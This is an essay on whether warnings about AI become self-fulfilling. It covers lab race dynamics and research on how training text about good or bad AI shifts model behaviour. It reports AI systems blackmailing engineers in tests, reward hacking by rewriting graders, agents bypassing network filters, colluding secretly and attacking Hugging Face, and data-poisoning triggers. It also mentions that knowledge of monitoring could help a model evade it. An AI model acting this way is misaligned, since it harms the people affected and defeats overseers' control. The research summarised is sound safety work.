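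Much of the research on AI safety wouldn't exist without the warnings, so anyone who blames them for the laboratories should also credit them with that research. Whether a two-year delay would have been worth losing it depends on how useful the research turns out to be.

### Racing a rival

In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, Scott Alexander explains why people worried about AI didn't campaign against AI companies the way environmentalists campaign against oil companies. He argues that shaming works best on companies that are sensitive to criticism, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a campaign would have slowed them and helped less scrupulous competitors catch up. He thought it would be better if one team had a clear lead and could study safety at its own pace.

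But every laboratory can think of itself as that team. Suppose two laboratories each choose between going carefully and racing. If both are careful, each gains 4, and if both race, each gains 2. If only one races, it gains 3 and the careful one gains nothing. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival is careful. Being careful then gains $4q$ on average, and racing gains $3q + 2(1-q) = 2 + q$, so being careful is better only if $q$ is above two thirds. If someone persuades both laboratories that there is a 40% chance that the other is racing, both will race, for the same reason that Merton's two nations arm, and the claim will become true.

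Talk has this power only if the laboratories prefer being careful together to racing alone. If racing alone gains 5 instead of 3, the average gain from racing is $2 + 3q$, which is always more than the $4q$ from being careful, so each laboratory races whatever anyone says about the other. People who complain about race rhetoric are therefore assuming that the racers would rather not race. Anthropic's behaviour gives this some support. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

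In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that merely talking about a race can be dangerous, because it can make countries less willing to cooperate and more willing to cut corners even if nobody is racing yet. The atomic bomb shows how this can happen. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried for years to keep his colleagues from publishing on it, as henryaj recounts. Then, fearing a German bomb, he urged the American government to build one first. By 1942 the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb during the war. The Americans finished theirs in 1945, and the Soviet Union had its own in 1949. Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew, but it still produced a race in which the main rival had dropped out.

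Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that something similar was happening with China. He found little evidence for the claim, made by many Americans in technology and politics, that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence, and he thought the claim was useful to companies that wanted to avoid regulation. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek, do say that they want to build AGI. By the summer of 2026, according to henryaj, a Chinese laboratory had released a model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best at a fraction of the price. henryaj thinks the American effort to stay ahead may have triggered the Chinese one. American restrictions on chip exports probably did as much, by giving China a reason to become self-sufficient.

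The most influential case for racing is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, that the American government would take over its development, and that the United States had to build it before China did. Gideon Futerman, in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), objected that the essay helps to create the dangerous contest between states that it describes. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund that bets on his forecast. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, though many others were saying similar things by then.

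Aschenbrenner answers the objection in the essay itself. He thinks China will make an extraordinary effort once its leaders wake up to AGI, whatever Americans write, and that only a clear lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and then offer China a deal. But if China's leaders still had to wake up to AGI in 2024, they weren't yet racing, and a widely read essay urging America to beat them might wake them up.

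*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, is a story with the opposite purpose. An American company races a Chinese one to automate AI research. In one ending the race continues and the AIs kill everyone, and in the other the Americans slow down in time. Its authors called it a forecast, not a recommendation, and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said in an interview in May 2025 that he had read it. When the interviewer asked whether the United States might pause, he took up the story's race rather than its warning, saying that he didn't know because China might not pause.

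The authors' defence is partly fair, since a forecaster isn't responsible for every reader. But if a forecast leads powerful people to act, its accuracy depends partly on what they do, so the authors can't treat accuracy and influence as separate. Henry Farrell's *Our Future Is Being Devoured By Feral Thought Experiments* compares the whole genre of such scenarios to Land's claim that the history of capitalism is an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence.

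Farrell also mentions Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it. The Contrarian says that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. Of all the stories about AI, the basilisk fits the theory of hyperstition most closely, since it threatens only people who have heard of it and take it seriously, but nobody seems to have founded a laboratory because of it.

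### Does every forecast help to sell AI?

Some critics argue that both hopeful and gloomy forecasts about AI help the people who sell it. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that predictions by powerful people are often orders in disguise. On The Maybe's podcast *Beware the AI Prophets*, she gives the everyday example that someone who tells you it will rain in a couple of hours may be telling you not to go for a walk. Similarly, an executive who announces that his product will change history wants people to buy it, and if enough of them believe him and do so, his prediction comes true. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) calls believing such predictions uncritically "obeying in advance". She says frightening predictions can also help the executive, who may want more power in return for promising to control what he has made.

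This is Merton's mechanism, except that the prophet knows what effect his prediction will have. Like Verdon, Véliz advises people not to let gloomy predictions upset them, and she says she doesn't want to stop or slow AI. Unlike him, she also distrusts hopeful predictions. She wants AI that uses less energy and doesn't spy on people, and she would rather people prepared for the future than predicted it. She points out that smart glasses have failed before despite heavy promotion, and that customers could make them fail again. This is a good reason not to feel helpless, but it also limits her theory, because if people can ignore an executive's orders, the products they do buy must appeal to them for some other reason.

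Véliz recommends asking who is making a prediction and what they stand to gain. This test works well for executives whose companies are about to sell shares to the public, but poorly for people who give up money to issue a warning. The latest alarm began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. According to an NDTV report that September, he left before his shares vested.

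*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that fear and hope work together. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" lasts longer because its promises are too large, vague and distant for anyone to check, and investors keep investing in the meantime. Talk of extinction helps by making AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and by presenting the people who build it as its responsible guardians. One of his examples is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers to prove that its users are human in a world full of AI. Altman can thus profit from both the problem and the remedy. Belsunces Gonçalves also points out, as the CCRU did not, that readers know a novel is fiction but may not recognise fiction in a technical report.

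The theory relies on what executives have said, and he doesn't measure how investors responded. He also mistakenly places the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause, after Altman's Senate testimony in May. And he treats AGI as almost entirely speculative, which leaves out how much the systems had improved. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) is more cautious. It compares essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024 and finds that both men admit the risks, include them in an optimistic story, and imply that the future needs their companies. Barkett acknowledges that this doesn't show whether the essays persuaded anybody.

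Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the industry has imposed and saying critics should challenge it rather than argue about probabilities. The Contrarian thinks the story is convenient because speculation about what a machine might do distracts people from its makers' decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and The Contrarian complains that OpenAI talked about the agents' autonomy instead of answering for its own lax security.

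That is a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the industry invented the story. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stephen Hawking's warnings, and neither man was selling AI. The companies got the story from people like Yudkowsky.

AI companies have not all used fear to promote themselves, either. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) describes a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published that May. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed it, but nobody from Meta did. Meta and Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and often attacks the warnings, would presumably also have wanted to frighten people if doing so were simply good for business. Fear may still suit a company that wants customers and regulators to see it as the responsible one, which would explain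 why the leading companies used it more than their rivals did.

### Warnings that slowed things down

For years the warnings had little visible effect in slowing AI development. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, saying that people might misuse it. Newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release, and these reports also publicized the model. The letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but none of the leading laboratories paused. Musk signed it the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

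In 2026 warnings began to come from inside the leading AI companies. Their employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on the speed of development. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from people at Anthropic and 330 from people at OpenAI. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

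By then OpenAI had already slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) says that the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. OpenAI paused training more widely in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) attributes that pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) links it to incidents over the summer. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that the company also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October,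 after tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within the limits it had been given.

These pauses followed actual incidents, so the warnings were not their only cause. The warnings may have contributed, because people who have read about machines escaping control will see a breached filter as more than a bug to fix. OpenAI had also had a written scale of dangerous capabilities since 2023, which it probably wouldn't have drawn up if nobody had been worried. But two weeks is short compared with the year or more by which the warnings may have brought the boom forward. The September pause could last longer, since OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

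Other companies have continued developing AI. Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay (Reuters, September 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). Google announced its own new flagship model on 30 September, with access restricted at first. The day before, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, reported that the president did not intend to slow AI down.

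*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reported that China and the United States have also agreed to talks, including a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such talks, and evaluators inside the companies, would matter most if the competitors would prefer not to race, since each could then check whether the other was slowing down without relying on anyone's word.

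## Can stories about dangerous AI make AI systems dangerous?

Stories about dangerous AI can make a language model somewhat more likely to misbehave in tests, because the model learns from them how an AI is supposed to act. Researchers can easily produce this effect by adding a lot of such text late in training. Post-training, when developers teach a model to be a useful assistant, usually weakens the effect. It is less clear whether the novels, films and essays already on the internet have had much effect.

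Warnings about AI can influence founders and governments only by persuading people, and Verdon's war between man and machine requires humans who threaten the machines. Training text can influence a model without either, because a company can train it on millions of pages that none of its staff have read. Land said that hyperstition depends on how sensitive an object is to what people suppose about it. Language models are unusually sensitive in this sense, since engineers train them partly on descriptions of AI.

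### How a model learns to play an AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of people and characters behave. In stories, detectives ask questions, butlers are polite, and computers often lie to people and resist being switched off.

After pretraining, the model only continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into a chatbot by formatting the conversation as a script with labelled speakers and letting the model write one of the parts. In post-training, they teach it how to write that part, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that people prefer. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, describe the result as role play, in which the model takes on a character and refines it as the conversation continues.

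Post-training can't cover every situation. Suppose a model is post-trained only on ordinary chats, and a company then lets it run an email account, where it reads that an engineer is about to shut it down. It has no example of what a good assistant does next, so it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including from fiction in which computers often fight back against being shut down.

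In March 2024 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had two long conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He opened one with a prompt from LessWrong that told Claude nobody would see its words if it whispered, and asked for a story about its situation. Claude wrote about an AI called Charlie, a stock figure of science fiction, who longs to talk freely, pretends to be a limited assistant while its owners watch, and stops pretending with humans it trusts. When Shanahan asked about Claude's consciousness, it called this a question "that I ponder often". But as Shanahan and Singler explain, such a model does nothing between a user's messages, so it has no time to ponder. The line makes more sense as something a thoughtful machine in a novel might say.

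In the other conversation, Shanahan had Claude play a computer with godlike powers, and it soon announced the arrival of Maitreya, the future Buddha. Hyperstition came up too, so models can presumably now draw on the CCRU's idea when they talk about AI. Shanahan steered both conversations heavily, and when Claude once refused to go on, he argued it out of its objections. The transcripts are good evidence of the roles a model can play, but not of how it behaves without such steering.

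### Turner's hypothesis

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named this worry "self-fulfilling misalignment" in March 2025. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users don't want. Turner's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* argues that if a powerful model's pretraining text includes a blog post forecasting that such models will turn out badly, the model becomes more likely to adopt the bad goals described in that text. He wrote of the "dark irony" of creating evil AI because people worried about it. This would be a case of performative prediction, because the forecast would help cause what it forecasts.

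Turner also warned that such text could help a model evade security and monitoring. A well-disposed model might still learn from a research paper how its overseers watch it, so this danger would remain even if stories had no effect on a model's goals.

The hypothesis requires models to be able to learn behaviour from descriptions alone, and a 2023 experiment showed that they can. Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements about invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. When they later told the model that it was this chatbot, it answered in German, although it had seen no example of the chatbot doing so. This worked only when the training text described the chatbot in many different wordings, which suggests that repetition matters.

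Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then persuade an AI company to try them on a large scale. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the effect was still "pretty hypothetical". Researchers have since done some of what he asked for.

### Training models on good and bad examples

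Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), training language models from scratch on different collections of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot has. Each learned from about 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, then another 50 billion of better-quality text.

The researchers trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they removed documents about AI and documents with negative portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the web pages, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, which other AI models had written in the style of news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. One model's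 extra documents described AIs that took a harmful action when the stakes were high, while the other's described AIs that behaved well, often after considering the harmful action.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI with almost any goal. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and the extra documents covered the situations they describe. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the extra documents also affected the models' answers about situations the documents didn't cover.

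The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The last column gives the rate on the article questions after identical post-training, when the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
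| Ordinary text, with bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text, with bad examples only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Ordinary text, with good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Ordinary text, with good examples only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it lasted. They cut harmful choices to a fifth on questions that matched the documents and to less than a sixth on questions that didn't. Post-training slightly raised the rate of harmful choices in some of these models, perhaps because its safety training covered topics like toxic language rather than AIs that seek power.

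The results for the bad examples are harder to interpret. When the researchers spread these examples through the whole of pretraining, as stories about evil machines are spread through internet text, the examples added only six points on the matching questions and nothing on the others. After post-training, the model that had read them was safer than the model that hadn't, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it, as other researchers have found with toxic text. Tice and colleagues can't explain why this model's rate fell early in the second stage of training, while it was still reading bad examples.

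The bad examples did lasting damage when they made up half of the final billion tokens before post-training. Even after post-training, that model was worse than the ordinary one, at 43%. No ordinary collection of web pages is half stories about treacherous AI, but a company that trained a model last on a lot of AI safety research could come closer to that proportion.

The comparison with filtered text comes nearest to Turner's question, because it concerns stories that people actually wrote. Filtering lowered the rate from 45% to 31%, but it also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so frightening stories can't explain the whole difference. And a model that guesses between two answers will be wrong half the time, so 45% may reflect confusion as much as a preference for the misaligned answer. The ordinary model was also the most swayed by the order of the answers among the models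 before post-training. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the same position would score exactly 50%.

The researchers also gave the models a personality test covering traits such as ruthlessness and a willingness to manipulate people. The filtered model did worse than the ordinary one, probably because it had learned so little about AI that its answers were closer to random. A model trained on filtered text plus bad examples scored lowest on the nasty traits. This result doesn't fit a simple theory that stories about bad AI make models bad.

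Tice and colleagues also put the same questions to OLMo 2, an ordinary model of about the same size that was not trained on the added documents. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the harmful action 8% of the time, about as often as the best of their own models. Its makers had presumably post-trained it more thoroughly. The result doesn't refute the experiment, in which every model had the same post-training, but it suggests that good post-training can achieve most of what the good examples did.

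The results also call for caution because the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The quiz tested which answers the models chose, not whether they would deceive anyone, and these models are too weak to carry out a complicated plan. Good examples also failed to prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave worse in general.

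### Documents about cheating

An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested whether training on documents about reward hacking could change a model's tendency to do it. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by rewriting the test it was meant to pass. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it always cheats when it has the chance and one in which it never does. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it.

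They then trained several models on one set or the other and tested them on tasks with an incentive to cut corners. Their largest model cheated 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after training on documents saying that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on documents saying that it doesn't. A smaller, Haiku-class model's rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first kind of training and fell to 2.9% after the second. The documents about cheating had no such effect on one of the larger models, and the researchers don't know why.

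Claims about cheating had a stronger effect on what the models wrote in their private notes. Reasoning about how to maximise reward appeared in 0.5% of the largest model's notes at first and in 7.3% after it had read the documents about cheating. The share also rose, to 2.2%, after the model had read documents saying that Claude is honest. Some of those documents argued that honesty is the best way to earn reward, and the model seems to have learned to think about reward from them.

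The most serious misbehaviour was rare. After very light post-training that taught only the format of answers, Haiku models that had read about cheating tried to overwrite the code that graded them in 0.09% of programming tasks, compared with 0.02% for models that hadn't. Realistic post-training reduced this to about zero. The models that had read about cheating still cheated slightly more in milder ways, though some of the differences may be due to chance.

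The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, discusses such results in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a post it wrote because readers had told it not to publish frightening scenarios. The group accepts that models can learn from stories about themselves, but says this usually requires the story to be extremely prominent in the training text, with little or no post-training to correct the effect. Hu and colleagues say much the same about their own method, which used a very large amount of text, all of it at the end of pretraining.

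In another experiment, they first trained the models on examples of helpful answers until all of them showed little interest in reward. They then placed the models in a new environment that rewarded cheating as well as honest work. All the models began to cheat more, but those that had earlier read about cheating wrote much more often about seeking reward. Post-training had apparently hidden the effect of that reading without removing it. This matters because companies now train their models for long periods on tasks with automatic rewards, some of which a model can earn by cheating.

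### Blackmail and science fiction

Anthropic has blamed science fiction for one of its test results. In 2025 it reported that AI models from several companies would sometimes blackmail people in invented scenarios. In the best-known scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, and it threatens to expose him. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of tests.

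In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of the model using software tools by itself. They think Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

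Some evidence for this comes from a related test about sabotaging research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse if the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, so under another name it may have relied more on what it had read about AIs in general.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing those expectations. They trained a model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the model misbehaved much less often than one trained without them. Training on a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through a further round of training, though that round rewarded harmless behaviour.

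Good stories therefore help, but this doesn't prove that bad stories caused the trouble. A patient may recover after taking a vitamin without ever having lacked it. To test the cause, Anthropic would have to remove the science fiction from the pretraining text and train a large model again, which is expensive. Tice and colleagues did something like this with small models and got the ambiguous results described above.

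The most efficient remedy was a small set of chats, rather than fiction. In these chats, which totalled only 3 million tokens, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. They brought misbehaviour nearly to zero, although Claude itself was never the one under temptation. The researchers also tried about 10,000 examples in which Claude turned down temptations like those in the tests, but these only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the answers so that Claude also gave its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test, but it used a mixture of methods on those models, so the result can't be credited to the stories alone.

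### Novels written for machines

If stories can shape a model, people can write them for that purpose. Aaron Silverbook runs a project called Hyperstition, which produces fiction about well-behaved AI. In 2025 Scott Alexander's grant programme gave him $5,000 towards about five thousand AI-written novels in which things go well. Alexander funded the project even though he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project thought that stories about dangerous AI were a minor problem.

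Tice and colleagues tested two collections of fiction, and they thank Silverbook's team for stories used in part of their research. One collection contained 5,219 works, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which the boy has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These works are nearly 170,000 tokens each, the length of a long novel, so Silverbook's novels probably went into this collection. The other contained 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous being whose name was an invented symbol, so that the model would have no earlier associations with it.

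The researchers call the results negative. Both collections did much worse than the article-like documents in the main experiment. But a model that had read the stories about the virtuous being chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary model when the researchers told it that it was that being. It had learned how the character behaves, but the lesson didn't extend to AI assistants.

Novels may be an inefficient way to teach this. Most of the words in *Huckleberry Finn* are about the river, the raft and the other characters, and the AI companion rarely has to choose between obeying its makers and deceiving them. The successful documents dealt only with that choice and closely resembled the test. The researchers add that models as small as theirs may be unable to apply a lesson about kindness on a raft to a question about sabotage.

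Anthropic had more success with far less fiction. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 short stories, some 30 million tokens, to their other documents, and this reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were simply about a difficult conversation with a user. The narrator describes the AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, copes with criticism and stays calm, because the researchers wanted to give their model what they call good "mental health". They don't know whether this psychological detail matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work. Their models were much larger than those of Tice and colleagues, and they tested them after further training on ordinary chats.

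These experiments are the most careful attempts so far to produce a hyperstition on purpose. The stories are openly fictional, as the CCRU's theory allows, and their makers measured the effects. The successes came from developers who chose exactly what a model read and when, which an author who puts a hopeful novel online cannot do.

### Misbehaviour without a story

AI systems can misbehave without having read anything. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that it had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while it caught fire and crashed into other boats. It scored higher than human players. The program learned to do this because hitting the targets earned points. It could not have learned it from a story, because it could not process language.

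The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test of their hacking skills, may have had a similar cause. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

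On METR's reading, the hundreds of machines that conspired in secret were trying to learn how they were scored, as one would expect from systems whose training rewarded high scores. This finding concerns the agents' goal. It leaves open whether something they had read influenced their methods, which might strike a newspaper reader as science fiction.

What a model learns from rewards can also combine with what it has read. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes a paper in which Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. The model then began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage research. The researchers largely prevented the other misbehaviour by telling the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though the model still cheated.

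Their explanation is that the model had learned in pretraining that cheating and wickedness go together. Once it cheated, it went on to act like the kind of character who cheats. Telling it that cheating was allowed broke the connection. On this account, the rewards start the misbehaviour, and the text the model was trained on influences what it does next. The weblog's own comment is that if prompting is the only fix, there is no fix. That is a reasonable worry about relying on the method, but it doesn't count against the explanation.

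Kutasov and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who used good stories, don't claim to have solved this problem either. They say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments rewarded cheating.

### Write less, filter or add?

Some people conclude that researchers should publish less about how AI might go wrong. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, draws this lesson from Anthropic's experiment with documents about cheating. It argues that describing a threat on the public internet may make an autonomous AI more likely to carry it out.

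The Anthropic researchers who studied cheating noticed that text from earlier papers on AI safety had influenced some of their model's behaviour. Published tests can also become useless, because a model trained on text about a test may recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues dealt with this by experimenting on models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.

Any one author probably has a tiny effect. A commenter on Turner's LessWrong essay argued that self-censorship would make no difference among trillions of other tokens. Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples through pretraining, equivalent to some 800,000 essays of 5,000 words, and raised the rate of harmful choices by at most six percentage points. That increase disappeared after post-training.

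The share of the training text may not be the right measure, though. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a secret phrase appeared in its input, and that larger models, trained on far more text, needed no more documents than small ones. Teaching a model to respond to a phrase that appears nowhere else is much easier than changing its character, a subject that a great deal of its training text covers. But nobody knows how the amount of text needed to change a model's character grows with the size of the model.

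Silence would also be bad for people, because engineers can't fix a fault that nobody describes to them, and the public can't judge a danger that experts discuss only in private. Even if every researcher stopped writing, *The Terminator* and a century of other stories about murderous robots would remain on the internet. Merton doubted that appeals to good will could end a vicious circle, and asking thousands of novelists and researchers to keep quiet would be such an appeal. Another commenter on Turner's essay made the more practical suggestion that owners of websites that discuss misaligned AI block the programs that collect training text.

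Developers are better placed to act, because they choose their models' training data. They can filter out stories about dangerous AI without asking anyone to stop writing them. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, filtering lowered the average score on general tests of ability only from 49% to 48%. But a filtered model has less information about the situations in which an AI might do harm, so it may not recognize what to avoid and will be less useful for safety research. Filtering probably makes more sense for a narrow range of material. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help the model detect when it isn't being monitored.

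Adding good examples worked better than filtering, and it worked without filtering too. After post-training, a model that read good examples alongside unfiltered text was almost as safe as one that read them alongside filtered text (9% versus 7%). The added documents lowered scores on general tests by two to four points, which a company racing its competitors might mind, though the researchers expect to reduce this loss. They also admit that someone could use the same method to give a model bad values.

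Examples of good AI behavior also depend on the warnings that some people would like to suppress. Tice and colleagues took the situations in their main experiment from writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one passage of that scenario, an AI secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Claude Opus 4.5 turned the passage into the question about designing a successor, and other models then wrote thousands of documents about such situations, including some in which the AI makes the honest choice.
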